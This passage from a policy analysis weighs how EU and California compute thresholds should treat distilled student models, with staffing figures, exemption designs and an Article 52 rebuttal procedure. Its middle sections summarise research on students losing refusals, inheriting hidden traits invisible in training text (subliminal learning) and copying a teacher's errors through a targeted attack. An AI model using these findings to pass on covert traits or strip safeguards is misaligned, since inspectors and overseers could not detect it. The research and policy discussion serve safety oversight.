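Supporters of inheritance can argue that many of the models it puts over the thresholds belong there. Small models are cheap to run, so more people can use them, and each one may behave differently from its teacher. phi-4's developers chose synthetic data because they thought it taught the model better than ordinary text, which suggests that the teacher mattered.

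Small models have also caught up with older large ones. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay critical of compute thresholds, points out that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. One could argue that these models deserved as close a look in 2024 as GPT-4 did in 2023, if GPT-4 deserved one at all.

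An ability that once looked alarming may have spread to many small models without serious harm, and that could also mean the threshold is too low. Erben and colleagues argue similarly. They expect abilities that first appear in the largest models to become available with less compute, and they would deal with that mainly through other rules. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would cover many older models. For a student of a strong teacher, counting the teacher's full training compute has much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

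Hyperdimensional's main objection is that a fixed threshold covers more of the industry over time because compute keeps getting cheaper. Raising the threshold fixes that, but developers also learn to do more with less compute, so a higher threshold misses capable models trained with less of it. Counting a teacher's compute toward its students helps catch the missed models that became efficient by learning from a large teacher. But it also makes the growing coverage worse, because whenever a teacher crosses the threshold, its students cross too.

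The case for regulating students is strongest for those close to their teacher in size and ability. It is weakest for the smallest ones, which often gained little from a stronger teacher in the distillation experiments. A rule based on the teacher's compute would treat both the same. Considerably fewer students would be covered if the law exempted those whose teachers it already regulates.

### Could regulators assess them all?

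Regulators could not handle nearly every small model with their present staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, from the Croatian news site tportal, gives 37 and reports that the unit had trouble hiring and no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people at the AI Office, who are probably the same group.

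Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, puts the AI Office's entire staff at about 145 and estimates that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people. It attributes the shortage partly to the EU's fixed pay scales, which can't compete with what AI companies offer.

With 36 people, the unit would have about two to four people per model if it examined only the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommend. It would have roughly one person per model if it examined the 33 on Epoch AI's 2025 list, and one for every nine models if a strict inheritance rule brought in all 324.

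The unit already has a lot to do. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered model safety and security, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the Office. If that many companies are behind on a basic duty, a rule that relies on them to report every teacher model would probably start with large gaps in reporting.

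Under the Commission's guidelines, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. This deadline applies to DeepSeek's students, phi-4 and the two Llama 4 models. If the EU adopted full inheritance before then, it would have to deal with older students as well as new ones.

One reply is that the Commission does not have to assess every model that crosses the threshold. The provider does most of the work, including the evaluations, and the Commission can choose which results to check. A notification from a student model's developer could still be useful because it would identify the teacher, and officials could then concentrate on the few students that seemed unusually strong.

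That works only if providers can do the evaluations properly. The Commission says that the third-party model evaluation industry is still developing and that methods may be inconsistent at first. A few hundred extra models would need evaluators, and small developers would probably have the most trouble getting them. The Commission would also have to decide every case in which a provider contested the presumption, and many developers of weak students would have good reason to contest it.

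Sampling might make the number of covered students manageable. Erben and colleagues say that if evaluations keep finding minimal risk among the models above a threshold, the regulator should raise it. A regulator could likewise test a few students of different sizes from each powerful teacher, then drop the size ranges in which it found nothing worrying. It would need the developers' help to find the students.

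## Should a student be exempt when its teacher is already regulated?

A full exemption is hard to defend. The teacher's assessment gives a rough idea of how much dangerous ability the student could have acquired from it, but doesn't show whether the student refuses the same requests. In recent experiments, students refused less often or picked up a teacher's bad tendencies after training on text that looked harmless. A short set of tests on the student, with the teacher's assessment covering the rest, fits this evidence better than either a full exemption or a full second assessment.

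The question matters most in the EU, where full inheritance would put every student like S above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. If S were exempt, it would have only the duties of an ordinary general-purpose model, which already apply to it because its own training compute is above 10^23 FLOP.

### The case for an exemption

The teacher's developer has already had to evaluate the teacher and assess its risks. The student learned from the teacher only through its outputs, so if the teacher can't give useful instructions for making a nerve agent, the text it writes for the student won't contain them either. Students also tend to be weaker than their teachers. All five students that Boizard and colleagues trained on a large teacher's reasoning scored below it on all four of their measures. Assessing the student from scratch could therefore take a lot of work and mostly confirm what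 the regulator already knew, and the Commission's evaluation unit has only about 36 people.

Some students outperform their teachers. In an experiment by Bao and colleagues, a weak teacher helped a much larger student reach nearly twice the teacher's score. An exemption that assumes students are weaker than their teachers would have to exclude students that are as large as their teachers or that started from a strong model.

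The argument also depends on why T passed its assessment. T may lack a dangerous ability, in which case a smaller student probably lacks it too, unless it learned it elsewhere. Or T may have the ability, and its developer may rely on refusal training, filters and account monitoring to prevent misuse. Some of the ability could then reach S without any of the protections. The European Commission makes a similar distinction for models above the threshold. A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't use safeguards as grounds for removing the model from the systemic-risk class.

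### The case against

Much of what protects the public from a closed model lies outside its weights. The teacher's developer can filter prompts, suspend accounts and withdraw the model from sale, but the student does not acquire these protections from its training text. The student's developer has to build its own, and if it publishes the student's weights, anyone can run the student without them.

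Exempting an open-source student from the systemic-risk class would remove most of its documentation requirements as well as its safety assessment, even though nobody could recall the model after release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. These exceptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

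If a rival made the student S, the developer of the teacher T has never seen S and couldn't have included it in T's assessment. The rival chose the prompts, the starting weights, the other training data and any safety training.

### What passes to a student besides ability

#### Refusals

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* studied students that already refused harmful requests.

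A 2026 paper found that distilling student models on harmless tasks made them better at those tasks but more willing to comply with harmful requests, as scored by automated judges on four sets of such requests. The effect appeared across several model families, and the prompt templates, the fixed wording placed around each training example, made it worse. The experiments trained only small added modules (LoRA), but according to the paper, full training should have a similar effect of a different size. The loss of safety may come from further training in general and not from the teacher, but either way a regulator would have to test the student to detect it.

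Developers can also pass on safety behaviour deliberately. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered toward refusing, which refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students, built on four different base models, did not refuse harmless requests excessively, and the paper reports that they still acquired the safety features. The teacher's refusal rate would have been a very poor predictor of the students' behaviour.

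A teacher with weakened refusals raises the opposite worry. Earlier work found that refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations, so researchers can make a model refuse more or less by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) varies the teacher's refusals this way to study how the effect on a student grows as the teacher's safety gets worse. A regulator would need that kind of transfer ratio to infer anything about S's refusals from T's, but a ratio measured on one pair of models might not apply to another.

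#### Hidden traits

The best-known experiments on hidden traits come from Cloud and colleagues (2025), who called the effect subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, although the training data never mentioned them.

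Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model from Google. If a harmful trait can pass from teacher to student the same way, an inspector could read all the text the teacher wrote for the student and find nothing wrong.

How far this applies to S is uncertain. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged. All of S's parameters start from random values and change during training, so S may be at much less risk. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results are harder to interpret.

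*Imprinting* (2026) tests a case closer to ordinary distillation. Its teachers gave correct answers to the same reasoning and knowledge questions, but one tended to accept risks of harm to people and another tended to avoid them. Students of the first became more willing to accept such risks, and students of the second chose safer options. Checking the answers for accuracy would not have distinguished the two sets of training data.

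The paper also tests whether the teacher's influence survives distillation into a different model family, rewriting of the answers and later safety training, which are all normal steps for an outside firm. If the influence survives them, even a careful rival may pass on T's tendencies without knowing it. If it doesn't, the rival's own post-training matters more than T's assessment. Most earlier controlled studies used the same or closely matched models as teacher and student.

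A student can also inherit its teacher's mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* found that students copy wrong answers disproportionately, and demonstrated a targeted attack that works through the teacher. In its experiments, distillation often improved accuracy no more than random controls did. The paper recommends checking a teacher's typical errors and judging students on more than accuracy, which suggests that S's developer could use T's assessment to learn which mistakes to look for.

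#### Removed knowledge

If T's developer has made T forget details of dangerous pathogens, T's text shouldn't teach those details to S, which favours an exemption. But S also trains on 9 × 10^12 tokens that people wrote, and could learn the details from them. A student that starts from another company's open model might already know them. These are inferences from how distillation works, and none of the experiments above tested them.

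### Two rules for modified models

#### The EU's one-third rule

According to the European Commission, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for T is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

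If the firm can't find out or estimate T's compute, the limit becomes a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, because T is a systemic-risk model. That is a fifth of the limit the firm would face if it knew T's compute. If the compute used for the modification exceeds the limit, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the firm must notify the Commission and carry out the systemic-risk duties. The firm's technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary need cover only the modification.

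As Orrick notes, the limit doesn't apply to T's own developer.

The rule would miss almost every rival's student if the EU applied it to distillation. A student like S takes 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, including generation. A third of T's compute is about 44 times that, and the lower limit is about nine times that. A rival could reach a third by running T over as many tokens as T trained on, since a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a full training pass. But few students need the teacher to process that many tokens, and outside firms rarely have access to a closed teacher's full probabilities.

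The reasoning behind the rule fits students better than its compute threshold does. The Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above that threshold will change systemic risk. T's developer also can't foresee what a rival's student will do, however little compute the rival uses. A modifier can also remove refusals with very little training. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

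The one-third rule still appears to stand. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, though the Commission's text is from July 2025. Its summary of the threshold and open-source provisions matches that text, and it mentions no change to the rule.

#### California's derivative rule

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have assigned responsibility for a modified model according to the compute and money spent on modifying it. A teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million would have been a "covered model". Anyone who fine-tuned that teacher with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it.

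Other versions of T were "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. T's developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and take reasonable care to give them safeguards, whether or not it controlled them. Its duties on cybersecurity and emergency shutdown applied only to derivatives it controlled.

Under the bill's definition, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading a cheaper fine-tune was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. T's developer would still have had to protect T against unsafe modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

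Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the derivative categories could have included distillation. S seems unlikely to have qualified, because every category required a copy of the covered model, and S contains none of T's weights. If a legislature extended the rule to students, T's developer would be responsible for a rival's model that it couldn't test or change. The rival might have broken T's terms of use to make the model.

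### Six designs for an exemption

The table covers three students with S's design and assumes that the EU has adopted full inheritance. T's developer made the first after releasing T, a rival made the second from replies it bought, and the third comes from a developer that never released T. "Full duties" means the systemic-risk duties.

| Design | Student by T's developer | Rival's student | Student of an unreleased T |
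| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full exemption | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on whether the law covers T before release |
| Same developer only | Exempt | Full duties | Exempt only if the law covers T before release |
| Lighter duties | Short assessment | Short assessment | Full assessment |
| Minimum spend of $5 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Open teachers exempt | Full duties, unless T was open for over six months before work on S began | Full duties, unless T is open | Full duties |
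| Rebuttal under Article 52 | Full duties until the Commission accepts the evidence | The same | The same |

#### Full exemption

Exempting students whose teachers are already regulated would remove most of the effect of full inheritance, since students normally cross a threshold only when their teachers do. One proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos would do nearly the opposite and cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold.

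The law would have to define "already regulated", and being covered by the Act isn't enough. GPT-4o was on the market before August 2025, so if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. A student such as phi-4 could then be exempt before anyone had finished assessing its teacher. The exemption should at least require a completed assessment of the version of the teacher that produced the student's training text.

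Even an unreleased teacher might be regulated. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to providing a product or service to others, and writing the training text for a commercial student might qualify. If it does, selling the student could bring the teacher under the EU's rules, and a full exemption for students of regulated teachers would then cover the student. If it doesn't, the student would have full duties because its teacher was not regulated.

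Llama 4 may be a real case of students released before there was a finished teacher to assess. Meta released Scout and Maverick while Behemoth, their teacher, was still in training. A full exemption would have to exclude Scout and Maverick or let Meta release them on the promise of a later assessment.

#### Same developer only

T's developer can test S more easily than any other company because it has T's weights and test results and can compare the two models directly. That is a reason to ask it for a few tests rather than none. *SafeSteer* also shows how differently a teacher and its students can behave even when one team controls both.

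The design would also favour large companies. T's developer could release ten students without further assessment, while a small firm with an identical student would have full duties. It is better to treat in-house students as part of T's lifecycle, as the Commission's guidelines may already do, because T's continuing risk assessment would then cover them.

The law would need to say who counts as the same developer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* counts separate legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so a company couldn't become two developers by splitting the work between affiliates. For modified models, the Commission decides case by case, considering who controls the weights.

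#### Lighter duties that build on the teacher's assessment

Under this design, S's developer would name T, describe the data and training, and test what T's assessment can't settle. The experiments suggest what the tests should include:

- whether S refuses dangerous requests, tested after all further training is finished
- whether S shows harmful tendencies or mistakes that testers found in T
- how much dangerous ability S has in the areas where T had a worrying amount
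- what protections remain if the developer publishes S's weights

The EU's rules for modified models are a partial precedent for an exemption, since a modifier has to document only what it changed. But a modifier that exceeds the one-third compute limit on a systemic-risk model still has the full safety duties, so lighter safety testing for students would need new rules.

T's developer could easily compare S's results with T's. A rival that distilled S from T would have more difficulty, because it probably can't see T's assessment. The AI Office could compare the results itself, or tell the rival which areas to test without disclosing T's scores. If the regulator discovered that a rival had concealed its teacher, the rival would have to complete a full assessment of S.

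An unreleased teacher T would have no published assessment to build on. Its developer could assess T first or give the student S a full assessment. Either way, hiding T would not spare the developer any assessment work, so the design reduces the incentive to keep a teacher secret.

#### Minimum spend by the student's developer

A spending floor would spare universities and small firms. New York's dropped distillation clause set the floor at $5 million, and California's SB 1047 set it at $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model. SB 1047 adjusted its floor for inflation. It also priced compute at average cloud rates, so a company that owned its chips couldn't report an artificially low cost.

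These are the approximate costs of four students, at the $7 million per 10^25 FLOP that Erben and colleagues cite and at the higher rate implied by DeepSeek's figures for V3:

| Student | FLOP counted | Cost at the lower rate | Cost at the higher rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 3.8 × 10^23 | $0.3 million | $0.7 million |
| phi-4 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $0.8 million | $2.1 million |
| Maverick, without the cost of running Behemoth | 3.3 × 10^24 | $2.3 million | $6.4 million |
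| Scout, without the cost of running Behemoth | 7.0 × 10^24 | $4.9 million | $13.5 million |

A $10 million floor would exempt all four at the lower rate and all but Scout at the higher one. Spending is a reasonable guide to ability for models trained from scratch, because it grows with their size and data, but it is a poor guide for a student that starts from a strong open model. Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took perhaps 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $1,000 at the lower rate and $3,000 at the higher one. The floor would exempt students like that even though they gained a lot, and regardless of their safeguards.

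#### Openly available teachers

Casper, Bailey and Schreier would exclude open resources from the count, partly because anyone can already use them. An open teacher would therefore add nothing to its student's total.

The argument for exempting a student because its teacher is already regulated is stronger when the concern is missing safeguards than when it is ability. If the teacher's weights are public, anyone can remove its refusals, so a student without refusals adds less risk than it would if the teacher's weights were private. But a small student can run on cheaper hardware, which may put part of the teacher's ability within reach of more people.

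Under their possible exception, a developer would still count its own releases from the six months before it began the new model. Suppose T's developer publishes T's weights on 1 March. If it starts S in June, T counts and S's total is 5.038 × 10^25 FLOP. If it waits until October, the total is only 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A rival that starts in June also gets the lower figure. The delay would matter little to a company that can wait, though it might hurt one competing to release the newest model.

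A law would also have to define "open". The Commission's definition for its own open-source concessions excludes licences that forbid commercial use or redistribution, or that require a separate licence once a company has enough users. It would presumably also exclude licences that ban training other models on the outputs. This definition would stop a developer from calling a paid service open, but it would also exclude some models whose weights anyone can download.

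The EU's concessions for open models don't cover those with systemic risk. Exempting the students of an open teacher with systemic risk would therefore go further than the EU does for the teacher itself.

#### Rebuttal under Article 52

The EU could instead let each developer show that its student doesn't belong in the class. Article 52 of the AI Act already allows this for any model above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission describes the procedure roughly as follows:

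1. The provider notifies the Commission and explains why the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.
2. It supports the claim with actual or forecast benchmark results, and preferably with details such as the model's size, data and training methods.
3. The Commission decides whether the evidence clearly undermines the presumption. If it intends to reject the argument, the provider can respond first.
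4. If the Commission accepts, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the provider. They continue in the meantime.

S would have a good case for exemption. The test is whether a model matches the most advanced models at the time, and in the experiment by Boizard and colleagues, a student with 3 billion parameters scored far below its teacher on open mathematics questions. But the Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Counting all of T's training compute toward S would put S at five times the threshold, so its developer would need to show that nearly all of that compute came from T.

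The rival could use the same procedure without knowing T's exact compute, because developers can explain their approximations in a notification. The developer of an unreleased T would have to disclose T to explain S's count, which would give the Commission the information it most needs about S. Acceptance wouldn't be permanent, since the developer would probably have to notify the Commission again if it later trained S on ten times as much of T's text.

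But Article 52 wouldn't address the concern about safeguards. The Commission judges a model's abilities and won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove it from the systemic-risk class, so a lack of safeguards wouldn't keep a weak student in the class either. A student that has modest but dangerous knowledge and never refuses requests could be removed. Requiring a basic refusal test with the notification would solve part of this problem, but it would need a change to the rules.
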